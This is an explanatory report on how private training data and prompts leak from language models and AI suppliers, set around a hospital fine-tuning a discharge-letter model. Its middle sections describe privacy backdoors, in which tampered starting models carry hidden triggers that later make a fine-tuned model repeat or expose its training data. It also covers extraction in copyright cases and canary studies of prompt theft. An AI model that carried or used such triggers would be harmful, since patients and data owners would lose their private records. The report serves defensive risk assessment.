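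The full attack also depends on the model's design. It suits models that process each token along two parallel paths, such as Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version of the attack recovered only 38 of about 2,200 passages from GPT-2, which uses the more common sequential design. Text length also affects recovery. With 32 emails in the average, the attack recovered all of them when they were cut to 48 tokens, but far fewer when they were cut to 96.

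A federation of hospitals that trained on whole discharge letters would be well outside the conditions in which the attack did best. If the five other hospitals each used 16 letters of 400 tokens in a round, the average would combine 32,000 tokens. That is nearly eight times the 4,096 dimensions typical of a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the letters would be much longer than the texts tested. *Position-Enhanced Gradient Attack (PEGA) on Medical Language Models* reports that existing attacks do worse on clinical notes because of their specialised vocabulary and irregular format, but it also proposes a stronger attack. Short entries in small batches, such as one-line diagnoses, would be closer to the tests that succeeded.

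### Can the attacker confirm a reconstruction?

Domingo-Ferrer objects that even a convincing reconstruction is not proof if the attacker lacks the original data. This objection also applies to gradient inversion. He contrasts reconstruction with membership inference, where a threshold gives a definite, though sometimes wrong, answer. The attacker could run a membership test on a reconstructed record, but that test could also be wrong.

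For text, the check in the fourth step of the November 2026 attack largely answers this objection. The attacker has no original to compare with, but does have the gradient that the original produced. The attacker accepts a sentence only if at least three of its distinct tokens, including one near the end, left the expected pattern in that gradient at about the same strength. In the tests on short film-review passages, every accepted sentence was genuine. The check was less reliable elsewhere. Only 80% of accepted emails were correct at 64 tokens and 67% at 96, and for GPT-2 the figure was also 67%. An attacker in those cases would know that some accepted sentences were false but could not tell which ones.

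The objection is stronger for images. An attacker can use a gradient to confirm an exact copy, but most image attacks produce approximations, so the attacker has to decide whether an imperfect match is a poor copy of a training image or a different picture. Judging by eye can also mislead. *Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* describes attacks that use an image generator to make every result look real, whether or not it resembles a training image.

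Valadi and colleagues tested how much an attacker's prior knowledge contributes by starting the attack from a noisy copy of the true image. For three of five networks, the result was only as good as the noisy copy. An attacker who started with a typical chest X-ray might likewise end up with a convincing X-ray that belonged to nobody in the training data.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest server can recover rows from tables of numbers and know they are correct, even though nobody can recognise a wrong row by looking at it. The server sends out altered parameters that split a participant's records into groups, then uses an algebraic test to check whether a group contains only one record. If it does, division recovers that record exactly, as in the worked example.

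The server recovered all 2,048 of a participant's census records on income within 11 rounds and could confirm them all by the twelfth. An earlier attack found nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but the attacker could not tell them apart from about 430 false ones. Both attacks targeted a small, simple network, and participants who checked the parameters they received might notice the tampering.

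This matters for hospitals because many medical prediction models use tabular data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct the other's data from the model's parameters, and the project was not extended. The tests on photographs do not show whether that concern was justified.

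### Tampered starting models

The hospital's actual plan does not expose it to gradient inversion, because it trains alone, so nobody else sees its gradients. But the hospital did not build its starting model, so the supplier, or someone who altered the model in transit, could have prepared it to leak the hospital's training data.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered models' parameters so that some parts of the network stay inactive for almost every input. When a training example activates one of these parts, the ordinary training step writes the example into the parameters, because the gradient of the weights is a multiple of the input. The same relationship makes it possible to recover an input by dividing gradients. The activated part then shuts down, so later training does not overwrite the example. Someone who obtains the fine-tuned parameters can recover the example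 by comparing them with the original ones.

Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples this way, including recognisable greyscale photographs and nearly perfect copies of questions from BERT, a text model. The attacker needs the model's parameters, so the method would suit a thief or a dishonest host better than one of the hospital's doctors. It captures a few examples rather than a whole data set. It also made the models less accurate and sometimes ruined the fine-tuning. They tested it on models that sort inputs into classes, with fine-tuning that adjusted every parameter.

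A supplier that can only query the model recovers less, but if it had prepared the model for one particular record, it could later find out with certainty whether the owner had trained on that record. Feng and Tramèr also used fewer than 10,000 queries to recover an image from a small network.

Model owners often choose loose differential privacy settings because the real leakage is usually far below the mathematical limit. In the tampered-model attack, leakage came close to that limit, so a loose setting is unsafe unless the owner trusts the model's supplier.

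Wen and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, altered starting models to make later membership tests more accurate. Their attacker only needs to query the resulting model. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attack worked on several language model designs and survived fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small number of parameters.

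The largest reported leak through queries alone comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They trained a model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user requests from its training data. After someone else fine-tuned that model on new data, the same instruction made it repeat requests from the new data instead. They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In the best result under practical conditions, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the requests word for word. An attacker who knew the first word of every request could recover 94.9%.

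The tampering accounts for most of this. In one comparison, an attacker recovered 9.1% of the requests from a 7-billion-parameter model without tampering and 39.6% with it. Clean and tampered models did about equally well on general tests, so an owner would see no drop in quality.

The supplier still needs to query the fine-tuned model many times. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 answers for each likely first word, or 100,000 answers for 50 words, and many were wrong. The supplier could make these queries if a company offered its model to the public. The hospital lets only its own doctors use its model, so the supplier would first need a login or an accomplice.

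The attack also relies on a common training setting, which teaches the model to predict users' requests as well as the answers. Suppose the hospital fine-tuned its model on doctors' notes paired with finished letters. Training the model to predict only the letters should remove the memorisation of the notes that the attack exploits, although the model could still memorise the letters. Zhang and colleagues tried other defences, but none solved the problem. Owners could sometimes detect the tampering by asking for training data in words similar to the supplier's instruction, but not if that instruction was a nonsense phrase. Training for more passes could make the leak worse, and differential privacy reduced the leak but also substantially reduced the model's quality.

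People who contribute examples to a shared training set can also tamper with it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how they can plant examples that help them extract other contributors' data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes how code that comes with a downloaded model can, if the owner runs it, search the training data for items such as access keys and phone numbers. The hospital could avoid this danger by taking only the parameters and running them with code it trusts.

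Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes. A checksum would expose an altered copy of a well-known model, but not tampering by the supplier before publication. The researchers made all the tampered models in these experiments themselves, and there is no publicly known case of anyone stealing fine-tuning data this way. Such a theft would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has not happened.

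## Who has used these attacks outside research?

Outside research, copyright owners are the main users of training-data leakage attacks. They extract lyrics, music and articles from commercial models to show in court that the developers copied their work. No criminal is publicly known to have used membership inference, extraction or reconstruction to get private records, but many such attacks would leave no trace, so some may have gone unnoticed.

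### Incident collections and surveys

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists techniques separately from case studies. Membership inference is one of the techniques, and MITRE's *Infer Training Data Membership* defines it broadly enough to include property inference. But a technique's entry means only that someone could use it.

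Few case studies exist. The security company Trend Micro counted 31 accepted between 2020 and 2025, and EC-Council, which trains security staff, gives a total of 57 in an undated article. Both totals cover every kind of attack on AI, and some of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, so neither is a count of leakage attacks or of crimes. One case shows that people attack models for direct financial gain. MITRE puts the losses from that attack, on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system, at more than $77 million.

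The AI Incident Database also collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, mostly from the press. A leakage attack would appear there only if somebody noticed it and made it public. In September 2024, MITRE launched a scheme in which trusted contributors share anonymised data about AI incidents with each other (MITRE, 2024), so some organisations may know of attacks that the public does not.

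Surveys of practitioners have not established how often these attacks happen outside research. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how they use it, then compared the answers with the threat models of the six most-studied attacks. Every threat model matched some real use, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that would rarely be available in practice. The survey indicates roughly how many firms an attacker could target, but not how many have been attacked. Even a survey that asked directly about attacks would miss any that practitioners had not noticed.

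### Songs and photographs in court

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in favour of GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts repeatedly, and that nearly all of them were inaccurate inventions rather than copies. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data. According to a summary by the accounting firm PwC, the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025.

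GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, which runs a music generator. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs in question. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA used simple prompts that gave a song's title, lyrics and style, ran each one between 4 and 176 times, and submitted the outputs closest to the original as evidence. Including the lyrics did not give the model the disputed material, because the case was about the compositions. The court attributed the resemblance to the model's training data and design, not to GEMA's prompts. Suno can still appeal.

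Picking the closest of 176 outputs is a fair way to show that a model can reproduce a song, since a model that had never trained on the song would be very unlikely to produce its melody even once. But it is a poor guide to how often this happens, because a prompt that produces a recognisable copy once in 100 attempts has an 83% chance of producing at least one in 176.

The English High Court reached a different result in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The judge dismissed the claim that the model was itself an infringing copy. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway's summary of the ruling, there was evidence that Stability AI had trained on Getty's images, but the finished model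 did not store or reproduce them.

Getty did win on a smaller point, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed its trade marks by producing a few images with marks resembling its watermarks. Such a mark is good evidence of where the training images came from, but it appears on so many photographs that it reveals nothing about any one of them. Likewise, the hospital's letterhead in a model's output would identify the source of the letters but not a patient. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 10 November 2026.

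American courts have not yet decided whether a model can contain a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think this would be unsatisfying policy but is the most likely outcome under current law. Cooper led several of the extraction studies on books and Wikipedia, and Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases. If they are right, future cases will depend on how much effort extraction can take and still count as straightforward.

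### How often does ChatGPT repeat news articles?

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases that the court later combined. The publishers say ChatGPT "regurgitates" their articles, meaning it reproduces training text word for word. In September 2026 both sides asked the judge to decide the main questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

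The figures below come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives one side's account of the evidence, including the tests by the publishers' experts.

| What the experts tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 24 cases of verbatim copying (0.00012%) |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | No copying in more than 68,000 outputs |
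| More than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles | 2.3% of the text recovered on average |
| Publishers' own forced tests, with more than 250 million prompts | Some text from less than 2.6% of their works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works |

OpenAI also cites the rates that the publishers' experts found, which range from 0.000002% for *The Intercept* to 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News group. The experts cannot all have counted the same thing, since 0.000002% of 20 million conversations is less than half a conversation. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers conceded that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations might support their claim. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, at least eight times the 24 that OpenAI's expert later counted as verbatim.

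The number of copied passages per conversation is a reasonable measure of whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers. At 24 in 20 million, very few readers get an article this way, although a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200 copied passages. But the rate is a poor measure of what the model has memorised. OpenAI says that people do not use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles, so copying would be rare in ordinary conversations even if the model had memorised every article.

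For a publisher that wants to know whether a model contains its work, dividing by the number of works makes more sense, and the result looks less negligible. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000. The tests would probably recover only fragments of most of them, though, since they recovered less than a twentieth of each affected work on average. The publishers' experts also used models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have.

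OpenAI's safeguards also affect the count. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copied text and runs a filter to block such text, so conversations from after the filter was introduced test the model and the filter together. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million outputs from before the filter. Those outputs would be more informative about the model itself.

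The publishers also object to the sample. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, so that nobody could search them, and of replacing millions of those the publishers had asked for. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. The rate would still be roughly right if OpenAI lost or withheld conversations for reasons unrelated to copying, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did from the conversations that remain.

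It is also hard to decide what counts as regurgitation, because some chatbots look up web pages while answering and can copy from a page they have just fetched. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that the copied text looks identical to text from the model's parameters. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing the two, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Testing the model with web access switched off would separate them.

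The hospital needs to know how likely a determined attacker is to succeed for a given patient, especially for the most exposed ones, and none of these denominators suits that question. The 0.00012% rate comes from people who were not trying to extract anything, using a model trained on vastly more text than the hospital's. If the hospital's doctors request 20,000 drafts a year, that rate would mean one copied passage in about 40 years, but an attacker could ask about the same patient a thousand times.

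### Why membership inference is weaker evidence

A membership score is evidence only if the expert knows how often works outside the training data score as high. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain its models without a given article for comparison, and comparing the article with later ones may only detect the difference in date. Ivan Habernal, who studies privacy in language models, says in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* that membership inference can provide evidence that a developer trained on a book but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about the original training data.

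The problem grows with the number of works. The publishers' experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the case, which leaves about 4.5 million. If OpenAI used none of those, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 4,500 of them.

Extraction avoids most of this because a long, distinctive passage is very unlikely to appear by chance. The Munich court relied on that argument in the lyrics case. The argument is weaker for short passages. According to OpenAI, the longest verbatim matches from the publishers' experts were 29 and 43 words, and a passage of that length could be a quotation that many outlets printed. Extraction also fails for most works. The forced tests extracted nothing from more than 97% of the publishers' articles, but that doesn't prove OpenAI left those articles out of its training data.

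People who sue can often prove membership better by searching the training data directly. In September 2024, OpenAI offered to let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers complain that this was slow and restrictive, but a direct search settles the question, which a statistical score cannot do. Membership inference is most useful where no court can order such a search, or as grounds for requesting one.

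A copyright owner can make the test much stronger by planting a canary before publication. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random phrases, hides one in an article and keeps the other 999 private. A model that never trained on the published phrase has a one in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others, so the publisher knows the false positive rate exactly without needing comparison models. However, a model may not memorise a phrase it sees only once.

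Auditors can use the same principle on ordinary records. Before fine-tuning, the hospital could set aside 1,000 letters at random. These would differ from the training letters only by chance, so an auditor could use them to measure the false positive rate, which an outsider has to guess. The auditor could also check extracted text against the original letters. Both kinds of attack are therefore practical tests for a model's owner, and easier for the owner to run than for a thief.

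### What the lack of recorded attacks means

Criminals may have no recorded successes because they rarely try, because nobody notices when they do, or because there are easier ways to get the same information. How much the empty record is worth depends on how likely an attack would be to get into it. If there have been N attacks and each had a probability d of becoming public, independently of the others,

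probability that none is on record = (1 − d)^N

If one attack in ten becomes public, 30 attacks would leave an empty record only about 4% of the time, so there have probably been fewer than 30. If one in a hundred does, it would take nearly 300 attacks to make an empty record about as unlikely. If almost none do, the empty record tells us almost nothing about how many attacks there have been.

If the attacker already has the model's parameters, d is probably close to zero, because the model's owner sees none of the queries. The victim is also unlikely to work out what happened. A patient whose diagnosis becomes known, for example, would suspect a relative or a receptionist before a language model.

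An attack through a service leaves queries that the operator could log, so the lack of known cases is better evidence here. But the queries may look ordinary. The hospital's doctors, for example, routinely ask for letters to be drafted for named patients. The operator also has to search its logs to find an attack. In May 2025, OpenAI told the New York court that it had no mechanism to search a large set of its logs for specific content. The publishers say this was untrue and that OpenAI had already run such searches. If OpenAI's statement was true, even one of the largest AI companies could not easily have found an extraction attack after the fact.

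Still, the lawsuits suggest that lack of interest explains much of the record. Extraction suits copyright owners because they have the original text to compare with the output, they need only prove that the model can reproduce it, and they may win damages. A criminal after medical records has none of these advantages. Criminals are probably put off because they cannot tell which results are real, and because they may be able to get complete records through a security failure elsewhere. The price of the queries is probably not the obstacle, since Rijo mentions a study in which extracting email signatures cost around $200.

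This explanation best fits outsiders who can only query the model. It fits less well for someone who has stolen a model without its training data, because they have no complete records and can try as many attacks as they like. It could also stop being true if hospitals protected their files better but kept sharing models freely, since the model might then become the easier target.

To help separate the explanations, an operator could hire testers to attack its service without warning its security staff, then estimate d from the share of attacks the staff notice. It could also search old logs for signs of extraction, such as hundreds of nearly identical prompts about one person. Attacks are probably rare if staff catch most of the test attacks and the old logs contain no real ones, but if staff miss most of the tests, the lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare.

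What criminals steal and sell would help show whether they find leakage attacks worthwhile. If thieves who copy a company's files regularly take the patient records and ignore the models, the attacks are probably not worth their time. It would be strong evidence that the attacks are worthwhile if sellers began to offer fine-tuned models for the private data in them, or if victims received ransom demands quoting text that existed only in a training set.

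The hospital could also gather its own evidence by planting records of invented patients, each with a phone number that it monitors and has used nowhere else. It would put one group only in stored letters kept out of fine-tuning, and the other only in the fine-tuning data. A call to a number from the first group would mean that someone had got into the files. A call to a number from the second would suggest that someone had extracted it from the model, but only if the hospital had deleted the prepared training files and checked that the model could be made to repeat the number. Years without a call would, on their own, be weak evidence that no attack had happened, since an attacker may never ask about an invented patient.

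## How does data leak from AI suppliers without any attack on the model?

Data leaks from AI suppliers when thieves copy customers' requests, when someone publishes a working password by mistake, and when people read conversations as part of their job. These leaks expose the exact text, so nobody has to infer it from a model. Researchers and suppliers documented several of them in 2026, but no criminal is publicly known to have obtained private records through a training-data leakage attack.

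### Two million planted secrets

The most detailed evidence comes from canaries, which are unique secrets planted in prompts (the requests that customers send to a model) to detect leaks. From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing canaries such as a private web link or a key to a cloud account with Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) reports that the canaries revealed break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored.

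These providers run models for other companies, as the hospital's hosting company does. Many customers reach them through a router, a service that offers many models through one account and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. The request may go through other companies on the way, and each can read all of it.

According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys were real but opened only empty accounts, which logged every attempt to use the keys. Each key appeared in only one prompt. No legitimate system had a reason to use it and nobody could have guessed it, so any login attempt meant that someone had read that prompt. Dragos could then look up the prompt's model, router and privacy setting. This method produces practically no false positives, whereas a membership test always produces some.

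The researchers cannot tell from one stolen key which company on its route leaked it, so they have to compare routes. Suppose they send 400 keys, 100 through each combination of two routers and two hosts, and someone later uses 60 of them. If all 60 went to the second host, 30 through each router, the leak is at that host or at a company behind it. If all 60 went through the first router, split between the two hosts, the router is the likely source.

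Dragos also mapped the routes. Each request included a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. When a request was slightly faulty, each router wrapped its own error message around the one from the next company, which exposed the chain of companies. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos could not identify.

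The method detects thieves only if they try the secrets. Someone who wanted patients' notes would have no reason to log in to a cloud account, so Dragos's count of leaks is a minimum.

### Who read the prompts

The largest of the three breaches exposed a couple of hundred AWS keys, which Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause.

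The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, so a single attacker had probably broken into both. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the providers were also handling real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

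The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. This also makes the lack of recorded leakage attacks weaker evidence, because a company that does not notice someone copying whole requests would probably not notice a series of odd questions to a model either.

Other people read prompts without breaking into any system. One online marketplace for AI models sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers set low prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them. The same person tested several AWS keys, including one that Dragos had sent through a different router. That router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the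 marketplace, and its operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

Dragos also found that a system at an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", so the markings evidently made no difference. The same system also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models.

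An opened link does not prove that anyone kept the prompt, because an automatic security scanner might have opened it on arrival. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the secret link in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy. Dragos believes that copy included the whole prompt.

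The study calls for caution because Dragos sells security services and benefits from alarming results. Outsiders cannot check its findings against particular companies because it does not name them. The study tested prompts, not training sets, so it did not show that anyone had stolen data customers uploaded for fine-tuning. It shows that at least three providers had break-ins, but not how common break-ins are.

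*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a separate academic test that gives a rough idea of how common theft by routers is. The researchers tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Seventeen of the free routers, about 4%, used an AWS key that the researchers had planted. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the model's instructions to the customer's software. None of the paid routers used the planted key, but the sample is too small to show that they are safer with keys. Even if one paid router in ten used stolen keys, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none among 28.

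### Leaks that suppliers have confirmed

Several suppliers have since published their own notices, so Dragos is not the only source of evidence. Together AI told customers in *Security event* that some of the prompts they had sent in June and July 2026 had leaked. It had collected samples of prompts for software testing and kept them in a private store on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data sets. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for that store into a public code repository. Someone used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

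KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes two more cases. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that the company had deployed without all its usual protections, and could read requests as the server processed them. The affected requests were for one model and came through the router OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November 2026. At Novita, a routing error sent some requests to MiniMax, the developer of the model that customers had chosen. Novita said that third parties might have read or stored these requests.

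The Phala case suggests what a break-in at the hospital's host could expose. The attacker had access for about 18 days. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, its doctors would send notes on roughly 1,000 of them in that time. An attacker with the same access could read all of those notes, with no false positives and without knowing anything about the patients beforehand.

### What zero data retention covers

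Zero data retention (ZDR) means that a provider does not routinely store prompts or answers after it has processed a request. Customers usually cannot check whether a provider keeps this promise, and they can easily mistake other settings for ZDR. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that turning off training in OpenRouter's account settings excludes only the providers that train on prompts. Providers that store prompts for other purposes can still receive them.

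*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) also describes a notice that MiniMax published on 24 November. The company's security monitoring had copied web links from some forwarded requests into its logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from ZDR requests. MiniMax said it had deleted the recorded links and switched the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told its customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

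The four confirmed cases differ in how much a promise to store nothing could have helped:

| Supplier | What went wrong | Would storing nothing have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A thief downloaded stored samples of prompts | Yes |
| Phala | An attacker read requests while a server processed them | No |
| Novita | A routing error sent requests to another company | No, because the other company could still read them |
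| MiniMax | A security system logged links from requests and opened some | Only in part, because the system could have opened links without logging them |

ZDR therefore protects best against the theft of old data. An intruder can take only the requests that arrive during the intrusion, which is a real benefit if the provider would otherwise have kept years of patients' notes. ZDR doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. In two of the Dragos breaches, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR, and The Hacker News quotes Moore as explaining that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

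The promise also binds only the company that made it. If that company forwards a request to another, the customer depends on how the second company handles the data. A hospital that sends its model to a single host relies on fewer companies than a customer of a router does, unless the host rents its machines from someone else.

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model). Dragos had flagged some of those providers, and OpenRouter added other endpoints as a precaution. OpenRouter said it had notified all customers who might be affected, and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It has not named the providers it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the three that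 Dragos found to be breached.

OpenRouter is also adapting the canary tests to run regularly and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Providers must pass validation before they regain ZDR status. These measures are probably the most useful part of its response, because the ZDR label on those endpoints had depended largely on providers' own claims, and regular tests would give providers a reason to expect that someone would notice a broken promise. But a provider could pass every test and still store prompts, as long as it never used the secrets in them.

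### Passwords in public training data

People also leak secrets by publishing data sets for others to train on. The security company Truffle Security scanned every public data set on Hugging Face, which came to 7.6 petabytes (7.6 million gigabytes) in 187 million files. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 data sets. They included 8,594 database logins and 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, some of which appeared to belong to healthcare applications.

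Whoever put the data set together posted the secrets where anyone could download them, so an attacker needs neither a model nor a break-in. A model trained on such a data set might memorise some of the keys, but an attacker would gain little by extracting them, because the data set contains every key in full and the attacker can confirm each one by logging in.

One key gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information. Ayrey estimates it covered about 3.7% of the world's population, which would be about 300 million people. To avoid reading private data, the researchers only tested whether credentials worked and checked figures such as database size. Most of the data the credentials opened was less valuable. Many databases had names that suggested tutorials or hobby projects, and the median size for the most common type was 2.8 megabytes, although the largest held 617.7 gigabytes.

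Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it too has an interest in the result. Its count is easier to interpret than most estimates of leaks, because a credential either works or does not. But the company looked only for credentials, so its count does not show how many names, addresses or medical notes the same data sets contain.

Another of Ayrey's examples shows how a secret can get from a private conversation into training data. A chatbot user pasted in code that contained an AWS key linked to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and other people's copies spread the key to about 18 places. Removing the conversation from the original collection would have left those copies online.

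Cancelling a key makes every copy of it useless, but many owners do not cancel exposed keys. On 10 August 2026, researchers retested 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years and had worked when first found. According to Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 88% still worked. Of those, 768 gave full control of a company's AWS account. The median working key was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it.

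### From a stolen key to a stolen model

A credential can give access to a company's models as easily as to its data. Together AI's samples were in a private Hugging Face store, and developers keep private models in the same kind of store. If the hospital's host kept its model in one and published the credential by the same mistake, a thief could download the model and attack it without limits or logs.

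A thief who could reach both the model and the 20,000 letters would have little reason to take only the model, because copying the letters too would add very little time. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about two minutes. At 3 kilobytes each, the letters would come to 60 megabytes and take about half a second.

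Some credentials also let a thief change the store's contents. Ayrey found 237 Hugging Face credentials with write permission. An attacker could use one to replace a genuine model with a tampered one, such as those Feng and Tramèr built to capture the data later used for fine-tuning. Anyone who downloaded it from the usual address would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

VentureBeat reports that in 2026 OpenAI confirmed that attackers had compromised two employees' devices and taken credentials from internal code repositories. The confirmation came two days after an attack that put 84 malicious files in software packages. These packages carried valid certificates of origin because the attackers had released them through the genuine publishing process. OpenAI had been strengthening its defences after an earlier incident, but the two devices had not yet received the new settings. The confirmed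 theft was of credentials rather than model parameters, though a thief would need credentials to look for the parameters.

In two well-known cases, a model's parameters leaked through people who were allowed to have them. Meta began giving the parameters of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of a Mistral model. Neither recipient had to break into the developer's systems, and the hospital's host and its staff would not have to break in either.

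### Reading with permission

Some AI suppliers pay people to read customers' conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises several possible answers. OpenAI uses the ratings to improve the model. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review for this purpose.

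The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a program that removes personal information. OpenAI admits that the program can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they checked an automatic detector on medical text. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier requests, which may include where the user lives. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself.

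This differs from a breach because the supplier has approved the access, so access controls do not stop it and an audit of the logs would find nothing wrong. But a contractor would struggle to learn about a particular person. Without a username, the contractor would have to recognise someone from the details in the conversation. The contractor is also unlikely to come across a given user. If 500 contractors each read 50 conversations a day, they would read 25,000 a day in total, while ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. The greater danger for a patient is probably that a contractor copies a conversation, or that a thief gets into the contractor's account.

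The hospital could face the same issue if its host's staff read doctors' requests while investigating faults or improving the service. The contract determines whether they may, and removing the patient's name would not always conceal who the patient is. A discharge note about a rare disease in a small town could identify the patient to anyone who lived there.

### What a break-in costs

Someone who finds a working credential in a public data set can log in with almost no effort. Attackers have also begun to use AI for some of the work. According to The Hacker News, the attacker who seems to have broken into two of the providers started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing a network's defences, on 1 November, but only to confirm that stolen keys still worked.

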